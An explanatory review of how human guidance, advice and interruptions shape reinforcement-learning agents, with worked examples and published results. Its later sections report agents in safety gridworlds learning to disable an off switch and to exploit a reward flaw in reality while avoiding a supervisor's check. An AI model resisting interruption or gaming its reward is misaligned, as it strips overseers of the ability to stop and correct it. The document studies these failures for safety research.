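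The weight also has to suit the task. If a designer multiplied all the rewards by ten, the Q-values would grow tenfold, but the trainer's ratings would probably stay much the same. A weight that works well in one task can therefore have almost no effect in another. In their 2012 experiments with live training, Knox and Stone capped the weight at 100 for mountain car and at 200 for cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it.

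*Control sharing* avoids the problem of scale. With probability p, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Otherwise it chooses by its usual rule. In the 2010 experiments, p started at 1 and shrank by 2 per cent after each attempt, so it was about 0.49 after 35 attempts and about 0.13 after 100.

However, the strength of the agent's evidence makes no difference under control sharing, because a random draw decides whether the agent can overrule the trainer. If p is a half, the watering robot takes the trainer's preferred route on at least half of its choices, whether its own route is slightly better or a hundred times better. Knox and Stone add that abrupt switches between two ways of behaving can make an agent look erratic, which makes it harder for a trainer to give clear feedback.

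If people can step in whenever they like, a weight that only shrinks with time may be close to zero by the time someone helps. So in 2012 Knox and Stone tied the weight to recent training. The agent describes each situation by a set of features and keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each one. While a person is training the agent, the numbers for the active features rise. When the person stops, all the numbers decay. The weight in any situation is an average of its features' numbers, with more active features counting more, multiplied by the weight's maximum value.

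Suppose, for simplicity, that a situation in mountain car has just one feature, fully active. Each training step adds 0.2 to that feature's number, so the weight is 20 after one step and reaches its cap of 100 after five. In a very different situation, the weight stays near zero and the agent relies on its own Q-values.

Knox and Stone also compared action biasing and control sharing with two rules that affect learning. In reward shaping, the agent adds the predicted rating to the reward. In Q augmentation, it adds the predicted rating to the Q-value both when choosing actions and when updating. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both mountain car and cart pole, with no clear winner. Q augmentation came next and reward shaping last. Knox and Stone concluded that a designer should influence the choice of action and leave the update "unmolested".

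I think this is good evidence about the simplest form of reward shaping, but it comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, a variant of SARSA. With SARSA, the ratings are also less separate from the learned values than they appear, because biased choices still affect those values even though no rating enters the update.

### Treating a label as evidence

Before a robot can add a person's "that's right" to a Q-value, somebody has to decide how many points it is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) object in *Policy Shaping* that any such number is arbitrary. In a small version of Pac-Man, they found that action biasing with 1,000 points per label helped when 80 per cent of the labels were correct. When only 55 per cent were correct, the same value made the agent learn much more slowly than it would have alone.

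Their alternative, *policy shaping*, treats a label as evidence about which action is best. The algorithm, Advise, needs one assumption about the person: the probability C that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a best one is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose C is 0.8 and a person has called an action right three times and wrong once. Then Δ is 2, and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. With no labels it would be 50 per cent. Each "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4.

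This formula considers each action separately. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the person had exactly one best action in mind, so that "right" for one action counted against all the others. On that assumption, the labels alone would have the agent choose action a with a probability proportional to

C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

When C is 0.8, this amounts to giving each action a weight of 4^Δ. An action with one "right" label has a weight of 4, an unlabeled action 1, and an action with one "wrong" label 1/4.

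The agent also has its own policy, learned from reward. It combines this policy with the advice by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

For example, the watering robot in the home with two taps might have learned to choose the plant 70 per cent of the time, the sink 20 per cent, and its other actions 10 per cent. The person has given the sink one "right" label. The products are 0.7 for the plant, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the sink and 0.1 for the rest, so the robot now goes to the sink 50 per cent of the time and to the plant 44 per cent. Later the robot has learned a stronger preference for the plant, and without the label it would choose the plant 95 per cent of the time and the sink 4 per cent. With the same label, it goes to the sink only 14 per cent of the time.

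The agent therefore favours its own choice over the advised action when its learned odds for that choice exceed the labels' odds for the advised action. With C at 0.8, the agent needs odds of more than 4 to 1 to overrule one "right" label, and more than 64 to 1 to overrule three. Labels have no effect when C is 0.5. When C is 1, one "right" label rules out every unlabelled action, so policy shaping becomes an action filter.

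### When labels lose their force

In the experiments by Griffith and colleagues, a person's influence under Advise declines because the agent becomes more certain, not because of a set schedule. The agent uses Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. It draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action has the highest value to estimate the probability that each action is best. With experience, the ranges narrow and the probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

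Griffith and colleagues tested several rules for weighing advice in Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. They started with a four-by-four grid, then kept the same settings for a six-by-six grid with twice as many cars. On the larger grid, Advise still gave an improvement, but action biasing and control sharing had almost no effect because the person's influence had faded long before the agent finished learning.

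In Pac-Man, control sharing did far worse than no help when labels arrived after only one action in ten, even though every label was correct. Griffith and colleagues explain that its influence setting was too high for the amount of information in the labels, so the method gave control to labels that covered too little of the game.

These comparisons favour Advise somewhat. The teacher was a program, and Advise received the exact accuracy of its labels, while the settings for the other rules came from tests with perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values for C, its estimate of that accuracy. With a true accuracy of 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. Assuming 1 made learning faster in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare.

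With a different learner, the influence of advice can stop fading naturally. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues combined labels with ordinary Q-learning and a softmax rule at a fixed temperature of 1.5, and set C at 0.7. With correct Q-values of 9 for the plant and 6.75 for the sink, the watering robot would prefer the plant by only about 4.5 to 1. Two "right" labels for the sink would favour it by about 5.4 to 1 if the person has a single best action in mind, so the robot would go on favouring the sink forever.

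Cederborg and colleagues actually used the formula that considers each action separately, which greatly weakens praise. An action without labels has a probability of 0.5, and praise can raise another action's probability to at most 1. Praise can therefore at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled one, whereas criticism can bring its odds close to zero. With the same two "right" labels, the robot would still choose the plant between two and three times as often as the sink.

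The separate formula suits tasks with more than one good solution. Griffith and colleagues had to make sure that each state in their games had only one best action, so they subtracted 10 points from any extra ones. Cederborg and colleagues collected labels from 26 people who watched recordings of Pac-Man, and compared them with labels from a program that used one winning strategy. While learning on one of two boards, the agent averaged 426 points per game without a teacher, 444 with the program's labels and 462 with the people's. The program had marked good moves as wrong because they departed from its strategy, and people were probably more willing to accept alternatives.

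A more serious problem with both formulas is that they count repeated labels as independent evidence. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that some labels get corrupted on the way to the agent. This assumption fits someone who occasionally presses the wrong button, but not someone with a false belief. Someone who doesn't know about the second tap will call the sink "right" every time, and at a C of 0.8, ten such labels give odds of over a million to one that the sink is right. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who has misjudged an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

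Advise takes its labels after the agent has acted, so in its original form it uses feedback rather than guidance. But its calculation needs only a state, an action and an opinion about the action. If a person tells the robot to go to the sink, then before it moves, the robot can count this as one "right" label for going to the sink.

The earlier timing matters most when a first mistake would be harmful. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) applies policy shaping to advice because an agent that learns only from criticism may repeat a mistake several times before the criticism has much effect. It also allows deterministic advice, which puts all the probability on one action. Multiplying the agent's policy by this advice gives every other action a probability of zero, so the agent cannot overrule the advice.

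### Turning advice into reward

Another option is to leave the agent's choice rule as it is and give the agent extra reward for following advice. The person's preferences then reach the Q-values through the ordinary update. But the agent may find a way to collect the extra reward without doing the task. In a well-known case from 1998, designers added a seemingly reasonable reward for an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

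The watering robot could do the same. Suppose it holds an empty can in a home with one tap, and someone gives it a bonus of 6 whenever it arrives at the sink. The discount factor is 0.75. If the robot goes to the sink and then waters the plant, the bonus and the watering reward are worth 6 + 6.75 = 12.75. If it travels back and forth between the sink and the plant forever, it collects 6 on every second step, which is worth 6 / (1 − 0.75²), or about 13.7. The best policy is now never to water the plant, and a perfect learner will find it.

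Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state a number called its *potential*, written Φ, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the sink has a potential of 6 and everywhere else has 0, arriving at the sink adds 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 to the agent's reward and leaving it subtracts 6. The penalty comes one step later, so the agent discounts it to 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, and the round trip adds nothing. The same cancellation happens on any loop, and the best policy for the original task remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best policy in every task, apart from rescaling the original reward.

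A potential for states can mark the sink as a good place to be, but it cannot express a preference between two actions there. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action too:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

This is *potential-based advice*. It preserves the best policy as long as the agent adds Φ back when it chooses an action, taking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

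The condition is easy to overlook, and ignoring it can reverse the advice's effect. In the home with one tap, going to the sink with an empty can has a value of 6.75, and going to the plant first has a value of 5.06. Suppose the person advises going to the sink, with a potential of 4. Under the altered reward, the Q-value of going to the sink settles at 6.75 − 4 = 2.75, while the plant's stays at 5.06. An agent that compares these Q-values will go to the plant. If it adds the potential back first, it will compare 6.75 with 5.06 and go to the sink.

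At the start of training, when the Q-values are all 0, the sum is 4 for the sink and 0 for everything else, so the agent follows the advice. From then on, under the SARSA update, the sum changes exactly as an ordinary Q-value would if it had started at 4. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the corresponding result for potentials that depend only on the state. The advice therefore acts as a first guess at the Q-values, which the agent corrects as it learns.

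No schedule is necessary, because each visit replaces part of the guess with experience. If the learning rate is 0.3, the action brings no reward, and everything that follows still has a value of 0, the sum falls from 4 to 2.8 after one visit, then to 1.96 and 1.37. The agent overrules the advice as soon as another action has a higher sum. This helps if the advice is bad, but good advice also fades until the robot first waters the plant. A person can slow the loss by also advising the later steps, which then have values above 0.

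Knox and Stone point out that potential-based advice is nearly the same as Q augmentation. That may explain why Q augmentation did better than plain reward shaping in their experiments.

The original method also relies on the agent choosing actions by their Q-values. Policy-gradient learners adjust their action probabilities directly, so they may have no Q-value to add the potential to. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to such learners. This version also preserves best policies that involve chance, which an agent may need when it can't tell some states apart.

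### A correction to dynamic advice

People don't naturally express advice as potentials. A 2015 method, dynamic potential-based advice, lets an adviser give any reward for any action, such as 1 point for every move right or down in a grid. The agent learns a potential from these points while it learns the task. Its designers argued that if the potential started at zero everywhere, the agent would not need to add the potential back when choosing actions, and the advice would not change which policy is best.

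In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including one of the method's original designers, found a mistake in the proof. The agent has to add back the current potential, not the starting one, and the current potential stops being zero as soon as the agent learns from the adviser.

They checked this on a grid of four squares with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent settled on the best route with the correction, but never did with the 2015 method, even when they raised its initial exploration rate to 50 per cent.

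But the correction removed the benefit of good advice. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without an adviser, because its Q-values lagged behind the potential. The method learns the potential from the adviser's points with the sign reversed, so the potential of a recommended action keeps falling. Suppose the potential was −1 when the agent learned the action's Q-value, making that Q-value 1 too high. If the potential has since fallen to −2, adding it back makes the action look 1 point worse than it is, so the agent avoids it.

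Behboudian and colleagues returned to using advice only to influence which action the agent chooses. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the original reward and separately estimates the total discounted advice points that follow from each action. When choosing an action, it multiplies this estimate by a weight that falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, then adds the result to the Q-value. The main difference from action biasing is that the agent takes future advice into account. If an adviser gives 1 point for every step along a long route, the first step has a bonus of nearly 4 instead of 1 at a discount factor of 0.75.

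PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser and learned faster with the good one. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of fading to suit the advice. In the four-square grid, the advice's weight reached zero after about 5 attempts with the bad adviser and about 50 with the good one. Someone who doesn't yet know whether an adviser is good would have to guess the right speed. A slow fade still lets the agent find the best policy eventually, but it prolongs the effect of bad advice.

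| Rule | Where the advice acts | Effect on the learning update | How its influence fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic bonus, fixed | Choice of action | None | Differences between Q-values outgrow the bonus, or the designer lowers ξ |
| Heuristic bonus, recalculated | Choice of action | None | Only if the designer lowers ξ |
| Action biasing | Choice of action | None | The weight shrinks after each attempt, or when training stops |
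| Control sharing | Choice of action | None | The probability of using the trainer's choice shrinks in the same ways |
| Policy shaping | Choice of action | None | The agent's own policy becomes more certain, while the labels keep their weight |
| Plain reward bonus | Reward | The Q-values absorb the bonus | Only if the designer reduces the bonus |
| Potential-based advice | Reward and choice of action | The Q-values absorb the potential, and the agent adds it back when choosing | Experience gradually replaces the first guess |
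| PIES | Choice of action | None, since a separate estimate stores the advice | The weight falls in equal steps to zero |

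## Does steering the agent's actions distort the values it learns?

Steering does not distort the values of an agent that uses Q-learning and keeps its Q-values in a table, provided the agent still tries every action in every state often enough. This isn't obvious, because action biasing and similar rules change which experience the agent learns from, even though they leave the learning update alone.

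Q-learning always updates towards the value of the best next action. When the watering robot fills its can, the update is therefore the same whether it did so on request, at random or because filling had the highest Q-value. The update is also the same if the person then has the robot pour the water away. The person's guidance changes how often the robot updates the Q-value for filling the can, but not the number that Q-value approaches.

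Q-learning can therefore use experience from almost any source, including older versions of the agent and logs from a system that doesn't learn, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The proof that the values converge has two main conditions. The first is coverage, which means the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The second is that the learning rate shrinks slowly enough for the agent to correct any early mistake, but fast enough for random variation to average out. A rate of 1 the first time the agent tries an action, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on meets the second condition. Sophie's fixed rate of 0.3 doesn't, although a fixed rate also works if nothing in the task is random.

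### The branch nobody tries

A person can easily break the coverage condition. For example, suppose a fork's left branch ends in a reward of 1 and its right branch in a reward of 2. Both Q-values start at 0, and the person always sends the agent left. With a learning rate of 0.3, the Q-value of going left rises to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, and approaches 1, while the Q-value of going right stays at 0. When the person leaves, an agent that always takes its best-rated action will keep going left and receive 1 each time instead of 2.

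The agent values the left branch correctly. Its value of 0 for the right branch is just the starting value, but the error spreads to actions the agent has tried many times. Suppose the agent reaches the fork through a door. With a discount factor of 0.75, going through the door is really worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, but the agent values it at 0.75. If another door is worth 1, the agent will prefer that one and stop visiting the fork.

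Some random exploration fixes this if it continues after the person leaves. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the right branch on one visit in 20. High starting values also help. If both Q-values start at 3, the right branch's value is still 3 when the left's has fallen towards 1, so the agent tries the right branch as soon as it can. The starting value of 0.5 that Suay and Chernova gave their robot would be too low here.

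### What the heuristic theorems guarantee

Bianchi and colleagues proved that if an agent adds a heuristic bonus when choosing actions and has coverage, its values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. They assume a deterministic task, in which an action always has the same result in the same state. They also assume finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards and bonuses, and a discount factor below 1.

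The proof is short because the bonus never enters the learning update, so it can only interfere with the agent's coverage of states and actions. Bianchi and colleagues argue that the random steps of the ε-greedy rule preserve this coverage. For other choice rules, they suggest alternating between heuristic and exploratory steps, weakening the heuristic over time, or dropping it before training ends.

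They also put a limit on what a bad heuristic can cost. Suppose the agent takes the advised action b although action a is better. It does so only if b has at least as high a score once the bonuses are included:

Q(s, a) + ξ H(s, a)^β ≤ Q(s, b) + ξ H(s, b)^β

Rearranging gives a bound on the loss:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≤ ξ [h_max^β − h_min^β]

Here h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest bonuses the heuristic can give. If the advised action gets a fixed bonus of 4, the other actions get none, and ξ and β are 1, the agent can lose at most 4. The robot that skips the second tap loses 2.25, which is within the limit.

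The bound is much weaker for the bonus that Bianchi and colleagues actually recommend, which grows to whatever size it takes for the advised action to win. For that bonus, the limit becomes

ξ [(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) + η]^β

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. In their mountain car experiment, the rewards run from −10 to 1,000, γ is 0.99 and η is 10. The limit is then 101,010, although the car receives the reward of 1,000 only once, at the goal. They note that the values have a lower maximum in tasks like this, where the only positive reward comes at the end. Even so, the theorem says little more than that the agent cannot lose more than the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes.

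The loss in these theorems is also a difference between the agent's current estimates. Early in training, when those estimates are poor, the true loss can be large even if the estimated loss is small.

A more important limitation is that the bound covers a single choice. Suppose the watering robot is at the sink with a full can, and a person keeps telling it to fill the can. Going to the plant is worth 12. Filling a full can changes nothing and takes a step, so it is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9. With a fixed bonus of 4, filling scores 13, and the robot fills the can again. It has lost 3, which is within the limit of 4, but now it faces the same choice again. If this goes on forever, the losses add up to

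3 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.75² × 3 + … = 12

This is everything the robot could have earned. In general, a loss of up to B on each choice can add up to B/(1 − γ), which is 4B for this robot and 100B at a discount factor of 0.99. The robot's Q-values can be correct the whole time, but apart from its random steps, it never acts on them.

### When someone else changes the action

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved a more general convergence result that allows random outcomes and almost any way of changing the agent's actions.

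Their model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*, adds one function to the usual description of a task. The function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its own policy is π, which they call the virtual policy. The actions the agent actually carries out follow the empirical policy, another name for the behaviour policy.

In the simple case of an action filter, the function gives every forbidden action a probability of 0 and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If the robot would choose the plant 70 per cent of the time, the sink 20 per cent and its other actions 10 per cent, and the person allows only the first two, their probabilities become 78 and 22 per cent. The same model can also describe a worn motor, random exploration, or a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy before letting it act.

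Langlois and Everitt proved that when an agent's actions are modified during learning, Q-learning still converges to the values of the unmodified task, provided every action is tried often enough in every state. The agent learns what each action would be worth if it could choose freely from then on.

Ordinary SARSA updates towards the value of the next action the agent carries out, whoever chose it. If it converges, its values account for the person's later changes, but not for the possibility that the person replaces the present action, because Q(s, a) is the value of actually doing a. SARSA may also fail to converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a small task where there is no set of values for it to converge to.

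They also tested a variant called virtual SARSA. When a person overrides the next action, virtual SARSA still uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy for the update. It converges to the same values as Q-learning if it has coverage and its exploration fades out. Virtual SARSA is an on-policy method, so whether an algorithm ignores a person's changes depends on which next action it uses in its update, not on whether it is off-policy.

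These results assume that the system records the action the agent carried out. Recording the proposed action instead can seriously distort the values. Suppose the robot is at the only sink with an empty can and proposes to go to the plant, but the person has it fill the can. With the can full, the robot's best action is worth 12. If the system credits the result to "go to the plant", that Q-value moves towards 0.75 × 12 = 9. The correct value is 5.06, because the robot would have to come back for water. The robot will end up rating a trip with an empty can as highly as filling the can, which will become a problem once the person stops correcting it.

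Langlois and Everitt warn that an ε-greedy policy does not guarantee coverage when a person can override actions, because coverage depends on the actions the agent carries out, not the ones it proposes. Bianchi and colleagues could rely on ε-greedy choice because their heuristic leaves the random steps alone. At the fork, with ε at 0.1, an agent with a heuristic bonus for going left still goes right 5 per cent of the time. But if a person overrides every attempt to go right, including the random ones, the agent never goes right.

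### The off switch and the whisky

Whether an agent should ignore changes to its actions depends on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small tasks with opposite answers. In both, the agent moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points at the goal.

In Off-Switch, the agent has to pass through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops it until the attempt ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by detouring to press a button that disables the off switch. An interrupted attempt scores −100 and an uninterrupted one scores less than 50, so an agent that doesn't press the button averages below −25. Pressing the button takes only a few extra steps, but the designers don't want it pressed, because people need to be able to stop the agent.

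In Whisky-Gold, the agent passes a flask of whisky on its way to the gold. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90 per cent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tasks, at least ten times each. The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward, without using Q-values.

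| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best-rated one | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | One drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary SARSA | The one the agent carries out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None | Yes | No |
| What the designers want | | No | No |

Each algorithm got one task right and the other wrong. Q-learning leaves the off switch alone because, when the supervisor stops the agent, only the Q-value of the forced action falls. Walking on towards the goal keeps its high value, and the update uses the highest value in the cell. Using the highest value also leads Q-learning to drink the whisky. It values the state after drinking as if the agent could walk straight to the gold, so drinking appears to gain 5 points with no drawback.

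The results match the theory, with some qualifications. In Off-Switch, Langlois and Everitt had to use a fixed learning rate of 0.1 because the shrinking rate in their theorems made learning extremely slow. Individual runs of virtual SARSA also switched between pressing the button and leaving it alone during training.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action the system records as the agent's. Recording the intended move was a mistake for the watering robot, but it is right for the drunken agent. Q-learning then treats stumbling as part of the environment, learns that moves are unreliable after drinking, and avoids the flask. Langlois and Everitt note that this approach works only if the change to the action depends solely on the current state and the agent's choice in it.

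The values an agent should learn depend mainly on whether the person guiding it will still be there after training. If not, the agent should learn the values its actions will have without that person, as Q-learning does. But if someone will always block a certain corridor, an agent that ignores this will keep planning routes through it.

Langlois and Everitt's third task shows how much harm this can do. The agent can work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, exploiting the flaw earns 3 points and doing the job properly earns 2. But if the agent would exploit the flaw in the simulation, a supervisor aborts the real job, with a 3-point penalty. Q-learning learned to exploit the flaw in both places, and the supervisor repeatedly stopped it. Ordinary SARSA learned to stay in the simulation, where exploiting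 the flaw earns 1 point and the supervisor doesn't intervene. The evolution strategy learned to do the job properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

Q-learning earned the least of the three, but Langlois and Everitt say it is arguably preferable because its failure makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

### Safe interruptibility

Off-Switch is based on an idea from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. An agent is *safely interruptible* if people can interrupt it repeatedly during training and it still learns the behavior that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them out.

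In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If we ignore travel time, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor work.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in the environment. They proved that Q-learning is then safely interruptible and that SARSA is not. Their counterexample for SARSA uses a discount factor of 0.5. The first action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption, so repeating it gives a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 2 without interruptions, but it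 leads to a state where an interruption forces the agent to take an action with no reward. If this happens at least half the time, the second action's total is at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to prefer the second action, while SARSA learns to take the first. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, uses the same kind of update as virtual SARSA.

The proof for Q-learning still requires coverage, which fails if people interrupt the agent every time it reaches a certain state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore some interruptions. Under one of their schedules, with both constants set to 1, the agent ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and explores at random with the same probability when it is free to choose. On the 100th visit, that probability is 1/10.

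This schedule satisfies the theorem but produces very little exploration. If there are two actions and every interruption forces the same one, the agent will randomly choose the other about 4 times in the first 1,000 visits and about 7 times in the first million. The schedule also makes the robot most likely to ignore the stop button early in training, when it knows least. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance of obeying could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

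Safe interruptibility also does not prevent an agent from disabling interruptions by accident. An agent that is indifferent to interruptions has no reason to seek out the button that disables them, but it also has no reason to avoid the button if the shortest route runs over it. Leike and colleagues suggest teaching agents that disabling an off switch carries a negative reward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition of interruptibility for today's AI agents. It requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It recommends building these controls outside the agent's own reasoning loop, which gives a kind of protection that the agent's learned values cannot.

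### When a neural network replaces the table

When an agent stores its learned values in a table, each combination of state and action has its own entry, so updating one doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training it on one state changes its estimates for others. The states the agent visits most often have the most influence on those estimates. A person who changes where the agent goes can therefore change the values it learns, even if the agent tries every action in every state.

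The effect is clearest when the agent can't tell two states apart. Suppose the watering robot can't sense whether its can is full. Pouring at the plant gives a reward of 16 if the can is full, but if it is empty, the attempt ends with no reward. When a person guides the robot, the can is full nine times out of ten, so the Q-value of pouring settles around 14.4. When the robot acts alone, it arrives with a full can only one time in four, so pouring is worth only 4 on average and the learned Q-value is far too high, even though every update was correct.

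*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) studies merged states like these in general. In its simplest task, an agent has to walk down a corridor without knowing how far along it is. Ordinary Q-learning makes no progress even in very short corridors, but a variant quickly learns to walk to the end by sticking to one action until the agent's observation changes.

Eberhard and colleagues proved that this variant converges, but the values it converges to depend on how often the behaviour policy enters a merged state by each route. In one of their examples, a merged state has two routes in, and how often the agent takes each depends on how often it moves up. The first route accounts for 91 per cent of entries when the agent moves up 10 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent when it moves up 90 per cent of the time. The agent still finds the best policy available to it in tasks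 where the mix of routes doesn't affect which policy is best. In other tasks, guidance that changes the mix can lead the agent to a different policy.

The results from the table have held up in at least some experiments with small networks. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy method, for a million steps on Off-Switch. Rainbow ignored the interruptions and A2C learned to disable the switch. To get this result, they had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the action it carried out instead of the one it proposed. In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with the SARSA update avoided it.

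They also switched off multi-step returns, a standard Rainbow feature that adds up the rewards from several real steps before using an estimated value. This often speeds up learning, but the person may have chosen the actions in some of those steps. Suppose the robot fills the can, the person has it pour the water away, and it fills the can again. A one-step update moves the value of the first filling towards 9. A three-step update moves it towards 0.75³ × 12 = 5.06, so the robot learns too low a value for filling the can. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which helped its score but shows that a nominally off-policy algorithm can be partly on-policy in practice.

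Networks also make coverage more important, because they produce estimates for actions the agent has never tried, and some of these estimates are too high. An agent that acts on such an estimate gets a worse result than predicted and corrects the estimate. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes this as a self-correction mechanism in agents that learn from their own behaviour. If a person always steers the agent away from the overrated action, the agent doesn't correct the estimate until it acts on its own.

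If the network has a memory, an override can cause problems even after it ends. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that has to avoid other aircraft while a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering. They trained it with a policy-gradient method and left the overridden steps out of the policy's update, because the network's proposed actions hadn't caused the results. They did use those steps to train the part that estimates future reward, so its estimates include the supervisor's influence, much as SARSA's values do.

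Despite this precaution, overrides disturbed the network's memory, and the drone was more likely to collide with something after the network regained control. Conrad and colleagues then tried networks that take their own last proposal as input, along with a signal showing whether someone had overridden it. The best of these had 74 per cent fewer collisions after overrides than a standard network with the same training, and did no worse when nobody intervened.

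### When the person also supplies the reward

All the convergence results take the reward as given. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly assume that the designer has already chosen a correct reward function. But in Sophie's Kitchen, the player who guided the robot also supplied many of its rewards.

Langlois and Everitt's theorems allow random rewards, but the average reward for an action in a given state has to stay the same. People can easily violate this by rewarding the agent for following instructions, and their guidance then changes the Q-values through the reward. Suppose someone gives the watering robot a reward of 1 for going to the sink when told to, and nothing when it goes there unprompted. If eight trips in ten are on request, Q-learning adds about 0.8 to the value of going to the sink. When the person stops giving instructions, this addition gradually disappears, even though the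 task hasn't changed.

A perfectly consistent person can do more lasting damage. Suppose the person who doesn't know about the second tap gives the robot −3 each time it sets off for the plant with an empty can, because that looks like an obvious mistake to them. The value of going to the plant falls from 9 to 6, below the 6.75 for going to the sink. However often the robot tries both routes, Q-learning will converge to these values.

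## How much faster do guided agents learn?

In four comparisons involving human teachers, guided agents needed 39 to 55 per cent fewer actions than agents that learned from rewards alone. Two used Sophie's Kitchen and two used Suay and Chernova's Nao robot, so all four tested an action filter. In three of them, the only teacher was a researcher who had helped build the system. Guidance usually meant more human input as well, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the guidance itself.

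### Sophie's Kitchen with and without guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal first tested the best case, in which Thomaz trained 20 agents herself, ten with guidance and ten without. She used a shortened task that left out the stirring, among other things. She gave all the agents one reward, positive or negative, after every action. For the ten guided agents, she also clicked on the right object at every opportunity.

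The second comparison used people without that expertise and the full set of kitchen objects. Eleven players could use both mouse buttons, and 17 could only send rewards.

| Average per agent | Thomaz, rewards only | Thomaz, with guidance | Saving | Players, rewards only | Players, with guidance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the cake | 6.4 | 4.5 | 30% | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
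| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 39% | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 48% | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Failures before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 45% | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 40% | 124 | 63 | 50% |

The players saved a larger share of their actions than Thomaz did, but this doesn't show that guidance helps beginners more. Her task was shorter, and her unguided agents were already learning quickly from a reward after every action.

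The players' totals are also hard to interpret because people decided for themselves when Sophie was ready. From the first success onwards, players training unguided agents continued for about ten attempts, and those training guided agents for fewer than four. Perhaps the guided agents needed less practice, or their trainers became confident sooner. The number of failures before the first success doesn't depend on when people stop, so its 41 per cent drop is probably the safest estimate for ordinary players. In Thomaz's own sessions, both kinds of agent took about two attempts from the first success onwards, so the whole reduction in attempts came before that point.

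Guidance also kept Sophie closer to useful routes. Thomaz and Breazeal defined a good region of the task as every state on loop-free routes to the cake that are at most 25 per cent longer than the shortest route. Sophie spent 72 per cent of its time there with guidance and 60 per cent without.

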